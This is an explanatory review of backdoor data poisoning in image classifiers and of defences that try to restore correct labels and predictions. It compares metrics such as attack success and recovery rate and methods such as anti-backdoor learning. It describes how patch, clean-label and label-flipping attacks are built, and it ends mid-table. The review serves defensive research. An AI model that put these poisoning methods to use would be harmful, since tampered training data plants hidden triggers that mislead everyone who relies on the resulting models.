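# Recovering Correct Labels for Backdoor-Poisoned Training Samples

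## Backdoor poisoning and what it means to recover a label

A backdoor attack tampers with the training of a machine-learning model so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a certain pattern, the trigger. The model then gives an answer the attacker chose, the target label. In data poisoning, the most studied form according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker only alters part of a training set, and the victim trains the model. Developers collect images from the web, get them from outside suppliers or pay anonymous workers to annotate them, and strangers can interfere with the data in each case.

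Most defences aim to stop the trigger from making the model predict the target label. A model that meets this goal can still give a triggered input some other wrong label, so recovering the correct label is a separate task.

### A patched cat

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including cats and ships. Suppose an attacker picks "ship" as the target label, stamps a patch of 3 by 3 pixels on 5,000 of the images (a poisoning rate of 10%) and changes their labels to "ship". One of these images shows a cat, and its label has changed from "cat" to "ship".

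The patch looks the same in all 5,000 images, which otherwise share little that would justify the label "ship". During training, a network can quickly lower its error on these images by associating the patch with "ship". The other 45,000 images don't counteract this association because none of them has a patch.

*Mind Control Through Causal Inference* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the mechanism with a cat relabelled as a ship, and measures an attack of this design on ResNet-18, a common image-classification network. With no defence, the model classified 87.22% of ordinary test images correctly, but gave the target label to 100% of test images in which nine pixels had been changed to add the patch.

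Ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor, because a held-out test set contains no patches. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the attack, tested 90 backdoored versions of a handwritten-digit classifier. On clean images, their error rates were never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor.

### Two meanings of recovery

Recovering the cat's label can mean changing "ship" back to "cat" in the dataset. It can also mean training a model that classifies a patched cat image as "cat" at test time, and either can succeed without the other.

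Hu and colleagues recover correct predictions without correcting any stored labels. Their network trains on all the images mislabeled as ships, with an extra input (an attack indicator) that carries signs of tampering. At test time, they give it the indicator of a clean image. Under the patch attack, one version of the method assigned 85.64% of triggered images to their original label, close to its clean accuracy of 86.73%. The dataset is still poisoned, though, so anyone who later trains on it in the ordinary way will get a backdoored model.

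Conversely, correcting the dataset does not repair a model already trained on the poisoned version. A dataset whose labels are all correct can also produce a backdoored model, because some attacks need no false labels. In the same experiments, one such attack made the model assign the target label to 68.21% of triggered test images when no defence was used.

At test time, a defence can also reject an input instead of classifying it. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, separates methods that detect and reject a triggered input from methods that give it the correct prediction. Rejecting the patched cat image may be sensible in a photo archive, but it does not recover the image's correct label.

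### What each kind of attack leaves to recover

The patched cat is an example of a poisoned-label attack, in which the attacker changes both the image and the label. Abbasi and colleagues call this a "dirty-label" attack. Both kinds of recovery make sense here. The original label differs from the stored one, and a person can usually identify it from the image because a small trigger hides very little.

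That is also the attack's weakness. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score a training set with 100 poisoned images among 50,000. Of the 300 images whose labels matched the classifier's predictions least, about 20 were poisoned. A random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

A clean-label attack is designed to survive such an inspection. It alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. If the target is "ship", a patched training image shows a ship and carries the label "ship". Simply adding the patch fails because a network can recognise the ship by its shape, so training does little to make it rely on the patch. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class.

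Turner and colleagues therefore make the images harder to recognise before they add the trigger. One method uses a generative adversarial network, a model that produces realistic pictures from points in a compact space, to blend the image part of the way towards another class. The other adds a small adversarial perturbation. Among all images x′ within a distance ε of the original x, the attacker takes the one on which a separately trained classifier has the highest loss:

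x_adv = argmax L(x′, y, θ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, y the true label and θ the classifier's parameters. If ε is small, a person still sees a ship. But the ship is harder for a network to learn, so the network relies on the patch instead.

This attack leaves every label correct, so there is no label to recover. The poisoned sample's original label and target label are both "ship", and a defender who finds the sample and relabels it introduces an error. This is a practical risk because the perturbation is designed to push classifiers away from the right class, and such perturbations often transfer from one network to another. A model used to relabel the sample may well get it wrong. The predictions still need to be recovered, because at test time the attacker can put the patch on a cat, and the right answer is still "cat".

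*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduces FLIP, an attack that changes only labels and leaves every training image untouched. It suits an attacker who labels images on a crowd-sourcing platform but cannot alter them. The attacker first trains a private model on conventionally poisoned data, including patched images, and saves its parameters during training. The attacker then searches for soft labels, which give a probability for every class, to assign to the clean images. These labels are chosen so that each training step moves the parameters to nearly the same place as the poisoned step did. Finally, the attacker selects the images whose soft labels most strongly favour a wrong class and changes each image's label to that class.

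Flipping 1,000 of CIFAR-10's labels (2%) made the trained model give the target label to 99.4% of triggered images and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8%. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) matched the published result for 1,500 flips using a faint wave pattern as the trigger, with 99.73% attack success. But their single run with a corner patch reached only 32.4%, compared with 99.9% in the original paper.

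Relabelling can help most here, because the images are intact and only the labels are wrong. But the training set contains no trigger to look for, and changing one class back into another would not repair every label. In the version of the attack that makes a model classify triggered trucks as deer, Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 flipped labels were on truck images and 1,209 of the 1,500 had been changed to "deer". A rule that changed suspicious "deer" labels back to "truck" would miss the 291 labels flipped to other classes, and it could not correct the 203 flips on images that were never trucks.

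### The attacks that recur in experiments

Five attacks recur in work on recovery. The descriptions here follow the settings of Hu and colleagues, who ran the attacks using *BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023), a shared software toolbox.

- BadNets stamps the same small visible patch on every poisoned image and changes the label.
- Blend mixes a whole second picture, one resembling Hello Kitty, into each poisoned image and changes the label.
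- WaNet warps each image slightly instead of adding a pattern to it, and changes the label.
- ISSBA uses an encoder-decoder network to write a different, invisible pattern into each image, and changes the label.
- LC is the label-consistent attack, which perturbs images of the target class, adds the trigger and keeps their correct labels.

Without a defence, BadNets, Blend, WaNet and ISSBA all exceeded 99% attack success on CIFAR-10 in these experiments, while LC reached 68.21%. WaNet and ISSBA use triggers that vary from one image to the next. Abbasi and colleagues note that many classical defences work against a reusable patch but struggle with such triggers.

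Researchers classify and attribute these attacks inconsistently. Li and colleagues classify WaNet as an attack that alters only the data, while Wu and colleagues classify it as one in which the attacker also controls training. For LC, Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Shafahi and colleagues, but the toolbox credits Turner. Turner is the better attribution because the 2018 attack targets particular test images and uses no trigger.

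### What the defender knows and controls

The defender in Hu and colleagues' experiments fully controls training but does not know what the trigger looks like, how many samples the attacker altered or how those samples are distributed. Dey and Islam's defender knows even less, and has no sign that an attack took place.

Real defenders do not know how many training samples are poisoned, but some methods need that number to decide how many to remove. SPECTRE, for example, looks for outliers in a trained network's internal features and bases the number of samples it removes on the number poisoned.

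Methods differ in how much clean data they assume the defender has, and comparisons between them have to account for this. Dey and Islam assume no clean data, though their defender may use a public image encoder trained without the dataset's labels. Turner and colleagues used 1,024 clean images for their inspection and suggest that a defender could get such a set from a trusted source or by careful checking. The four methods in Li and colleagues' toolbox that repair a trained model all need some clean samples. Hu and colleagues assume the defender has only the poisoned dataset, but their method also needs at least one clean image at test time, and one version averages 100 clean images by default.

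### Why repair a sample instead of deleting it

Deleting poisoned samples is simpler than recovering their labels. A defender who could identify exactly the 5,000 patched images could delete them, keep 45,000 good ones and have little reason to do more. Real detectors are less exact and delete clean images too. Dey and Islam found that SPECTRE stopped the truck-to-deer attack but deleted 20% of every class, or 10,000 images, to counter 1,500 false labels. Their own audit, which checks labels against the features of the public encoder, deleted 6% and gave higher clean accuracy and lower attack success. On three harder pairs of classes, about a quarter of the attack remained after the audit. They also found that, past a certain point, catching more of the poisoned samples no longer reduced attack success.

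Relabelling can preserve training data that deletion would discard. A wrongly flagged clean image stays in the training set unchanged if relabelling returns its original label, and an image from a label-only attack becomes fully usable again. A patched cat labelled "cat" should also give the network an example in which the patch is present and the answer is not "ship", which deletion cannot do. The drawback is that a relabelled sample, unlike a deleted one, can still mislead the network, and under a clean-label attack every change of label is a mistake.

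### Why another wrong answer is still a failure

Gu and colleagues also backdoored a classifier of American traffic signs. It labelled 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Suppose a defence breaks that link, and the network labels the same stop sign as a warning sign. Attack success drops to zero because it counts only the target label, but a car that relies on the classifier still may not stop. Gu and colleagues also treated this outcome as an attack. They trained another network on triggered signs with randomly chosen wrong labels, and its accuracy on triggered signs was 1.3%.

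Defences do produce results of this kind. Hu and colleagues tested ASD, a defence that sorts the training data into cleaner and more suspect pools as the model learns, against the ISSBA attack on CIFAR-10. Only 4.16% of triggered images still received the target label, but just 12.60% received their original one.

Even a model that no one has attacked will misclassify some triggered inputs. The clean traffic-sign network in *BadNets* correctly classified 90.0% of ordinary signs and 82.0% of signs with the yellow square, presumably because the square covers part of the sign.

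## Measuring whether labels have been recovered

Researchers who study recovery usually poison a dataset themselves, so they know the trigger and have the original labels. They can therefore check every label the repaired model predicts. Real defenders have neither the trigger nor the original labels, which limits what they can measure.

### Four measures

Let f(x) be the label that a model gives to an image x, and τ(x) the same image with the trigger added. The original label is y and the target label is t. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. On a test set of N images:

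clean accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1{f(xᵢ) = yᵢ}

attack success rate = (1/N) Σ 1{f(τ(xᵢ)) = t}

recovery rate = (1/N) Σ 1{f(τ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ}

Attack success is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's target label, and recovery is the share that it assigns to their correct labels.

The recovery rate has several names. Hu and colleagues call it the attack recovery rate, and Wu and colleagues call it robust accuracy. *BDFirewall* (2025), which describes a defence that cleans each image before it reaches the model, calls it poisoned sample accuracy. Its formula uses f(P(τ(x))), where P is the cleaning step.

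Many papers don't measure label recovery. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) still describes attack success and clean accuracy as the "two standard metrics". *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), which proposes a way of training on poisoned data, counts a defence as successful if attack success falls below 20%. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) instead gives accuracy on clean and poisoned validation images in its main results and reports attack success in an appendix.

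These three measures describe a model. Repairing a dataset calls for a fourth, the accuracy of its labels. For M training samples, with ỹ as the stored label after repair:

label accuracy = (1/M) Σ 1{ỹⱼ = yⱼ}

The share of correct labels can be high before any repair. In the example of the patched cat, where 5,000 of 50,000 labels are false, 90% are still correct. In the label-only attack by Jha and colleagues, 98% of labels were correct, and the backdoor still worked almost every time.

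Counting altered and untouched samples separately is therefore more informative. Suppose a method corrects 4,000 of the 5,000 false labels but makes 900 of the 45,000 correct labels wrong. Overall label accuracy rises from 90% to 96.2%, but a fifth of the patched images still have a wrong label. If that label is still "ship", the patch may still trigger the backdoor. Under a clean-label attack, label accuracy is 100% from the start, so it cannot improve.

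### Low attack success with little recovery

Attack success and recovery can both be low, as in the earlier result for ASD against the ISSBA attack. ASD succeeded by the 20% threshold in *Mellivora Capensis*, with 4.16% attack success, but recovery was only 12.60%. Hu and colleagues measured 76.79% clean accuracy with ASD, compared with 87.80% without a defence.

Subtracting both rates from 100% leaves 83.24%, so the model assigned at least that share of the triggered images to a class that was neither the target nor the correct one. Ordinary error cannot explain so many, because the same model classified more than three quarters of untriggered images correctly.

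The same attack succeeded more often against DBD, a defence that first learns image features without using the labels, than against ASD, with a success rate of 14.90%. But DBD recovered 78.43% of the triggered images, 66 percentage points more than ASD. Which defence ranks higher therefore depends on whether they are compared by attack success or by recovery.

A recovery rate also needs to be compared with the highest rate a model could reach. Hu and colleagues use clean accuracy as this ceiling, reasoning that a model has little left to recover once it classifies nearly as many images correctly with the trigger as without it. This is less convincing when the trigger hides part of the picture. In *NT-ML*, Huo and Wolter (2025) tested their defence against Refool, an attack that overlays a reflection of another image. Attack success fell to 3.62% and clean accuracy was 82.71%, but recovery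 reached only 43.67%. They suggest that the blended images may be hard to classify. Testing a cleanly trained model on the same triggered images would show how much of the shortfall comes from the images themselves.

### Pairs that add up to more than 100%

A model gives each triggered image one label, so attack success and recovery should not add up to more than 100%, as Wu and colleagues state. Some published results exceed this limit. Hu and colleagues report 97.04% attack success and 12.27% recovery for a defence called CBD against the Blend attack, a total of 109.31%. Huo and Wolter report 99.97% and 10.03% for an undefended model under the LC attack, a total of 110%.

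The likely cause is images that already belong to the target class. If the target is "ship" and the model labels a patched ship as "ship", its answer matches both the target and original labels. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes, so these images can add as many as 10 percentage points.

The excess should then be smaller in datasets with a smaller target class. Huo and Wolter tested undefended models on CIFAR-10, GTSRB (43 classes of traffic signs) and CIFAR-100. The figures below are for BppAttack, which slightly changes an image's colours. The share for GTSRB is calculated from the number of training images Huo and Wolter poisoned.

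| Dataset | Target class as share of dataset | Attack success | Recovery | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.22% | 10.63% | 109.85% |
| GTSRB | about 5.7% | 92.86% | 12.57% | 105.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 99.52% | 1.37% | 100.89% |

The excess closely follows the size of the target class, but the sums alone do not show whether these images count towards both recovery and attack success or only towards recovery. Both papers define the two rates over the same set of poisoned samples, which suggests double counting.

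The results after a successful defence suggest the opposite. A repaired model should still label a patched truck as a truck. If "truck" is the target and those images count towards attack success, even a perfect defence would show an attack success rate of around 9% or 10% on CIFAR-10. Huo and Wolter report an attack success rate of 1.84% after their defence against BadNets, with 87.72% recovery. Hu and colleagues' best result against the same attack is 0.50%, with 85.64% recovery. Both papers therefore probably exclude the target class when they compute attack success but include it when they compute recovery.

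Either way, a fully backdoored model on ten balanced classes scores about 10% recovery without having recovered anything. If s is the target class's share of the test set, r is the published recovery rate and the model labels every triggered image of the target class correctly, the recovery rate for the other classes is:

r′ = (r − s) / (1 − s)

For CBD against Blend this gives (12.27 − 10) / 90, or 2.5%, instead of 12.27%.

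The ASD result still holds after the correction. Its recovery rate on the nine other classes is between 2.9% (if the model got every target-class image right) and 14.0% (if it got none right). The share of triggered images with some other wrong label is still at least 83%.

*Partial train and isolate, mitigate backdoor attack* (2024) removes the target class from the test set when measuring attack success, "to avoid errors". Removing it when measuring the recovery rate as well would ensure that both rates come from the same images. Readers cannot rely on the sum of the two rates to detect a mismatch, because after a good defence it usually stays below 100% even if the rates come from different sets of images.

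### How BackdoorBench scores recovery

Wu and colleagues include the recovery rate among the regular measures of their benchmark. They also measure the gap between 100% and the sum of the attack success and recovery rates. When the target class is excluded, this gap is the share of triggered images that get a wrong label other than the target, and they interpret a smaller gap as better recovery. However, a small gap doesn't always mean good recovery, because an undefended model with 100% attack success also has a gap of zero.

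Their robust improvement rate (RIR) avoids this by comparing the model before and after the defence:

RIR = [max(0, rise in recovery rate) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

An older score, the defence effectiveness rate (DER), has the same form but uses the drop in attack success instead of the rise in recovery. Both run from 0 to 1, and a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5.

The two formulas give very different scores for ASD under ISSBA. Attack success fell by 95.26 points and clean accuracy by 11.01, which gives a DER of 0.92. Hu and colleagues do not report recovery for the undefended model, but since its attack success was 99.42%, recovery would have been about 10% by their way of counting. The RIR is then about 0.46, slightly worse than doing nothing.

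Wu and colleagues plotted recovery against attack success for their attacks and defences on four datasets, using a ResNet-18 variant and a 5% poisoning rate. The gap was smallest on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), followed by GTSRB (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200). They conclude that recovery gets harder as the number of classes grows.

Ordinary error probably explains part of that pattern. Trained normally on clean data, the same network classified 70.97% of CIFAR-100 images and 57.81% of Tiny ImageNet images correctly. If it did no better on triggered images than on clean ones, even a defence that removed the backdoor completely would leave a gap of about 42 points on Tiny ImageNet. But ordinary error cannot explain the whole order, because the gap was larger on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10 even though the network was more accurate on GTSRB (98.11%) than on CIFAR-10 (93.65%).

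### Whether recovery is the defender's job

Hu and colleagues include correct predictions on triggered images among the defender's objectives, because a model that merely avoids the target label may predict random wrong labels.

They cite the IEEE Trojan Removal Competition of 2022 in support ("trojan" is another word for backdoor). Entrants removed backdoors from trained models, and the organisers scored them on clean accuracy, attack success and recovery, which they called poisoned accuracy. According to IEEE Computer Society (2023), 44 teams made 1,706 valid submissions, and six groups beat the best published baselines. The winners, from the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, reached 98.14% recovery with 0.12% attack success. The announcement doesn't give their clean accuracy, so it is unclear how close their recovery came to the ceiling.

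One of the competition's two main findings was that many classic defences overcorrect, removing useful knowledge along with the backdoor. Their developers had not noticed because they did not normally measure accuracy on triggered inputs.

Huo and Wolter define the defender's task more narrowly. Because the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive the target label, they argue that the defender only has to prevent that. They say that classifying those inputs correctly can serve as an evaluation metric but is not the defender's responsibility. They would reduce attack success first and then try to limit the loss of clean accuracy.

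They still report recovery, and cite it as evidence for their method. On CIFAR-10, their method had the highest average recovery of the six defences they compared, at 74.34%, with 3.30% attack success. More than a fifth of triggered images therefore still received a wrong label other than the attacker's target.

The disagreement is about what counts as the harm. If the harm is the attacker's power to choose the answer, breaking the link between trigger and target is enough. That may be adequate for a system that can reject suspicious inputs or pass them to a person, but a system that has to act on every input, like the car at the stop sign, also needs to recover the correct label. Either way, researchers who compute attack success already have the predictions needed to measure recovery, so they have little reason not to report it.

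### What 183 defence papers tested

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers evaluate backdoor defences. It covers 181 papers published from 2018 to 2025 at nine leading security and artificial intelligence conferences, plus two older defences that other papers often use for comparison. For each paper, it records the datasets, models, attacks, metrics and assumptions about the defender.

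Attack success was the most common metric, reported for about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences. Clean accuracy was reported for only about 48% and 39%, respectively. The metrics Abad and colleagues name include detection scores and running time, but not label recovery.

The defences were tested on a narrow range of datasets and attacks. Over 73% were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The review's conclusion says that 73% used only the two small datasets, but this is hard to reconcile with its finding that most papers used three datasets. BadNets and Blend, both from 2017, were the most common attacks, and the newest of the five most common dates from 2021. Most of the attacks changed labels, so the papers provide little evidence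 about clean-label poisoning.

About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack to evade it. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). Only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run, and most did not discuss how it affects a model trained on unpoisoned data.

Abad and colleagues then ran 15 defences themselves against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used four types of network and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, and also ran the defences on unpoisoned data. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time, and three defences did not finish within ten hours in some settings.

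Several defences severely reduced accuracy even when the training data was not poisoned. On unpoisoned CIFAR-100, average clean accuracy ranged from 82.4% with the BadExpert defence to 3.6% with AIBD. At a poisoning rate of 1%, AIBD reduced attack success to 0.1%, but clean accuracy was only 2.9%. A model that misclassifies almost every input rarely predicts the target label, but it can recover almost no correct labels.

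On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift combined near-zero attack success with useful clean accuracy. The other defences either failed to stop the attack or left clean accuracy too low to be useful. Across ten runs of the same BadNets test on CIFAR-100, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a difference of a few points between single runs means little.

These experiments probably make some defences look worse than they are, because the researchers used each method's default settings on every dataset. They acknowledge that tuning might have improved the results. They tested 15 of 183 defences, all on images. But their central criticism doesn't depend on the exact scores, because success on small images with a visible patch doesn't show that a defence works elsewhere.

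### Measuring without the trigger

A defender who does not know the trigger can still measure clean accuracy on a set of correctly labelled images. Abad and colleagues treat access to such a set as a standard assumption.

Images held out from the poisoned dataset are a poor substitute for a correctly labeled test set. Suppose 10% of them are patched images from other classes that have been labeled "ship". A model that classifies every image correctly scores 90%, while a backdoored model that calls the patched images ships and classifies the rest correctly scores 100%, so a defender who chooses the model with the higher score will choose the backdoored one.

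Attack success and recovery both require triggered images. The defender can search for a trigger by adding candidate patterns to clean images and checking how often the model gives one particular label. A plain count makes this search difficult, because a small improvement in the candidate may not change any of the model's answers. *DeBackdoor* (2025) uses a smoother score. For each clean image, δ is the probability that the model gives the suspected target label once the candidate is present, minus the highest probability it gives to any other label. Over b images:

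cASR = (1/b) Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

If the model predicts the target label, δ is positive and the image contributes more than 0.5. The constant λ sets how steeply this contribution changes with δ. At λ = 0 every image contributes 0.5, and as λ grows the overall score approaches the ordinary attack success rate. With a well-chosen λ, the correlation between the score and the attack success rate was 0.9998.

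A high score shows that the candidate trigger can control the model, but low scores for all candidates do not rule out a backdoor, because the search may have missed the attacker's trigger. A search over small patches, for example, would not find the warping that WaNet uses. The clean images have known labels, so the defender can also calculate a recovery rate for any trigger the search finds, though the rate for the attacker's own trigger may differ.

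Another option is to hold suspected poisoned images out of the training set, have people label them, and test the repaired model on them. This estimates recovery only for poisoned images that the detector can find. The detector's score cannot replace this test, because catching more poisoned samples does not always give more protection.

People can estimate label accuracy by checking a random sample of the repaired labels. Checking the labels that a method changed shows how many of the changes were right. Counting the false labels it missed takes more work, because they are rare among the labels it left unchanged. If 2% of the unchanged labels are false, checking 300 of them will find about six.

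## Finding poisoned samples and deleting or unlearning them

A defender who deletes poisoned samples has to find nearly all of them. In the example of the patched cat, 5,000 images carry both the patch and the label "ship". A detector that finds 95% of them misses 250. Even if the detector deletes no clean images, those 250 make up 0.55% of the 45,250 images left. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned CIFAR-10 at different rates with six attacks, and four of the six succeeded almost every time at a rate of 0.5%.

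Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) needs to find only some of the poisoned samples. It isolates a small set of samples that very probably carry the trigger, then uses them to make the model unlearn the backdoor.

### Why networks often learn the poisoned samples first

ABL relies on networks learning poisoned images faster than clean ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on nine poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, each with a different attack on 10% of the images. They tracked the average loss, which is high when the network gives little probability to an image's stored label. Under all nine attacks, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. Under six of them, the loss on poisoned images was close to zero after two epochs, or passes through the training set. The network generally learned stronger attacks faster.

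A network needs many epochs to fit the harder clean images, such as a cat that is half hidden or looks like a dog. It learns the patched images faster because they all share the same shortcut to the same label. Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn needs more poisoned samples to work.

The speed also depends on the model. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, gave the poisoned samples a weight β in the training loss:

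L(clean samples) + β · L(poisoned samples) + λΩ(w)

Here w stands for the model's parameters, Ω penalises large ones and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They measured how steeply the loss on triggered test images falls as β rises from zero. More poisoned samples, larger triggers and more complex models all made the loss fall faster. Some models with a large λ kept a high clean accuracy and barely learned the backdoor. Many of these experiments used simple classifiers on two-class problems with 1,500 training images, so the results may not carry over to large networks. But they suggest that a network does not have to learn a backdoor early.

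### A loss that keeps the easy samples apart

A defender could try deleting the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs. But this would miss the poisoned images that still have a high loss, and Li and colleagues note that strong attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Waiting longer makes the filter less accurate, because many clean images also have a low loss after about 20 epochs.

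ABL changes the training loss to stop the clean images from catching up. Let p be the probability that the network gives to an image's stored label, and let ℓ = −ln p be the usual cross-entropy loss. For the first 20 epochs, the network minimises the average over all training images of

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

While ℓ is above the threshold γ, the sign is positive and training lowers the loss as usual. Once ℓ drops below γ, the sign becomes negative and training raises the loss, so clean images should stay near the threshold. Li and colleagues set γ to 0.5, which corresponds to the network giving an image's stored label a probability of about 61%.

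The same rule applies to poisoned images, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee a gap. Li and colleagues expect the loss of poisoned images to fall fast enough to drop below the threshold anyway, and their test with BadNets supports this. After 20 epochs, they isolated the 1% of images with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10, all 500 isolated images were poisoned, compared with 26% when they trained without the threshold. The isolated sets from GTSRB and a subset of ImageNet were also entirely poisoned, compared with 89% and 21% without the threshold.

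### Unlearning with 500 of the 5,000 images

Deleting the 500 isolated images achieves very little, because 4,500 others remain. When Li and colleagues retrained a network from scratch without the isolated images, attack success stayed at 100%. ABL keeps them and finishes training with a different loss:

(average ℓ over the other images) − (average ℓ over the isolated images)

Minimising this makes the network fit the isolated images worse, which is called gradient ascent. Because all the poisoned images share a target label and, in BadNets, an identical patch, breaking the link between trigger and label on 500 of them also weakens it for the rest. Training runs for 20 epochs with the threshold, then 60 on the whole dataset to restore clean accuracy, then 20 of unlearning at a very low learning rate.

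ABL reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 3.04%. Li and colleagues also tried deleting the images they had isolated and retraining on the rest, which came closer to ABL's result when they isolated 20% of the dataset instead of 1%. Deleting those 10,000 images lowered attack success to 11.21%, but at least half of them were clean.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced average attack success from 97.73% to 7.69%, with an average clean accuracy of 84.76%. The same network reached 89.12% on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, so the abstract's claim that ABL matches the performance of training on purely clean data is too strong for this dataset. Applying ABL to the unpoisoned dataset lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, even though every image it unlearned was clean.

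ABL did worst against triggers that cover or combine whole images. Blend still succeeded 16.23% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 24.59% on GTSRB. Li and colleagues suspect that a trigger mixed into the background resembles patterns in clean images. ABL also becomes less effective when too much of the training data is poisoned. With half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, BadNets succeeded 4.98% of the time and Blend 27.28%, but with 70% poisoned, Blend succeeded 62.28% of the time.

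### Which way gradient ascent pushes

Gradient ascent moves a patched cat away from "ship", but nothing in the loss mentions "cat". Suppose the network gives each class k a score zₖ and turns the scores into probabilities pₖ with the usual softmax function. For an isolated image with target label t, one ascent step of size η changes the scores as follows:

change in z_t = −η(1 − p_t)

change in zₖ = +ηpₖ, for every other class k

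The ascent step lowers the score for "ship" and raises every other class's score in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the network gives the patched cat a probability of 90% for "ship", 6% for "dog", 3% for "cat" and 1% for everything else. The step then raises "dog" twice as much as "cat". If nothing else changes, "dog" will overtake "ship" before "cat" does, and the attack will have failed without the network recovering the correct label.

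This calculation assumes that training can adjust each image's scores independently. In practice, all images share the network's parameters, and the other half of the loss still trains the network on thousands of clean cat images. Once the patch has lost its influence, that training may be enough to make "cat" the top answer. Li and colleagues report only attack success and clean accuracy, which don't show whether this happens.

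Under a clean-label attack, ABL's ascent step trains the network away from the correct label, because the isolated images are patched ships labelled "ship". ABL reduced the success rate of the label-consistent attack to 0%, with clean accuracy at 89.03%, but neither figure measures whether the network still recognises a patched ship.

### Looking for poisoned samples in a network's features

Older detectors use a network's internal features instead of its loss. A defender trains a network on the poisoned data, then records the numbers that one of its last layers produces for each image.

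- Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and flags the images that lie furthest along it.
- SPECTRE first estimates the average and spread of each class in a way that a minority of outliers can't easily distort. It then rescales the features so that unusual directions stand out.
- Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller one.
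- Deep k-NN compares an image's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours in feature space and flags the image if the most common label is different.

These methods work only if the poisoned images look unusual in a feature space that the poisoned labels helped shape. A network that has learned a patch may well group the patched images separately. Li and colleagues found that activation clustering and spectral signatures accurately isolated BadNets images but did poorly on four attacks whose triggers they describe as more complex and covering the whole image.

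Label-only attacks such as FLIP put no trigger in the training images. To fit a truck labelled "deer", the network has to learn features that place the truck near the deer. Most of the truck's neighbours are then also labelled "deer", so a neighbour test does not flag it.

### The same test in three feature spaces

Dey and Islam tested this explanation by changing the features while keeping the attack, the labels and the detector the same. For each image i, their neighbour test calculates the share of its k nearest neighbours that have a different label:

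d(i) = (1/k) Σ 1{ỹⱼ ≠ ỹᵢ}

Here ỹ is the stored label, and the sum runs over the neighbours. They applied the test to 1,500 flipped labels meant to make a model classify dogs as cats when the trigger is present.

They measured detection with AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of poisoned samples caught against the share of clean samples wrongly flagged. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

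| Features | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 | 0.05 |
| DINOv2 (small version), a public encoder trained without labels | 0.967 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-32 trained on the correct labels | 0.995 | 0.86 |

The ResNet-32 trained on correct labels is a control, since a defender who had those labels would not need a detector. The same network gave nearly perfect results with correct labels and nearly useless ones with poisoned labels, so the failure came from fitting the false labels, not from using features from supervised training.

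An AUROC of 0.967 is less impressive than it looks. It means that a poisoned sample ranks below 3.3% of the clean ones on average, or about 1,600 of the 48,500, which is more than the number of false labels. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) reflects this because it depends on how many of the flagged samples are really poisoned. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.03 here.

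DINOv2 features have an advantage only in tests that compare an image with its label. Activation clustering, which ignores labels within a class, did much better on the poisoned network's features, with an AUROC of 0.903 within the target class compared with 0.122 on DINOv2 features. The poisoned network's features contained structure that clustering could detect because the network had learned from the attack, whereas DINOv2 had not.

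Dey and Islam also tested the trained network's loss as a suspicion score. Samples with a high loss were more likely to have a false label, with an AUROC of 0.757 for the dog-to-cat attack and 0.893 for the truck-to-deer attack. ABL isolates the samples with the lowest loss, so under a label-only attack it would probably select from the wrong end of the ranking. The comparison isn't exact, because these losses come from a fully trained network, while ABL ranks samples after 20 epochs.

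### What deleting the false labels costs

The audit that gave the best results in retraining compares each image with class averages instead of neighbours. With fᵢ as the image's DINOv2 features and μ_c as the average of all images with label c, its score is

p(i) = max over c of ⟨fᵢ, μ_c⟩ − ⟨fᵢ, μ_ỹᵢ⟩

The brackets stand for similarity, so the score measures how much better another class fits the image than its stored label does. False labels also distort the averages. To reduce this, the audit drops the 20% of each class furthest from its average and recalculates the averages.

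Dey and Islam counted how many images each method has to delete to catch 90% of the 1,500 false labels.

| Method | Truck to deer: deleted (of which clean) | Dog to cat: deleted (of which clean) |
|---|---|---|
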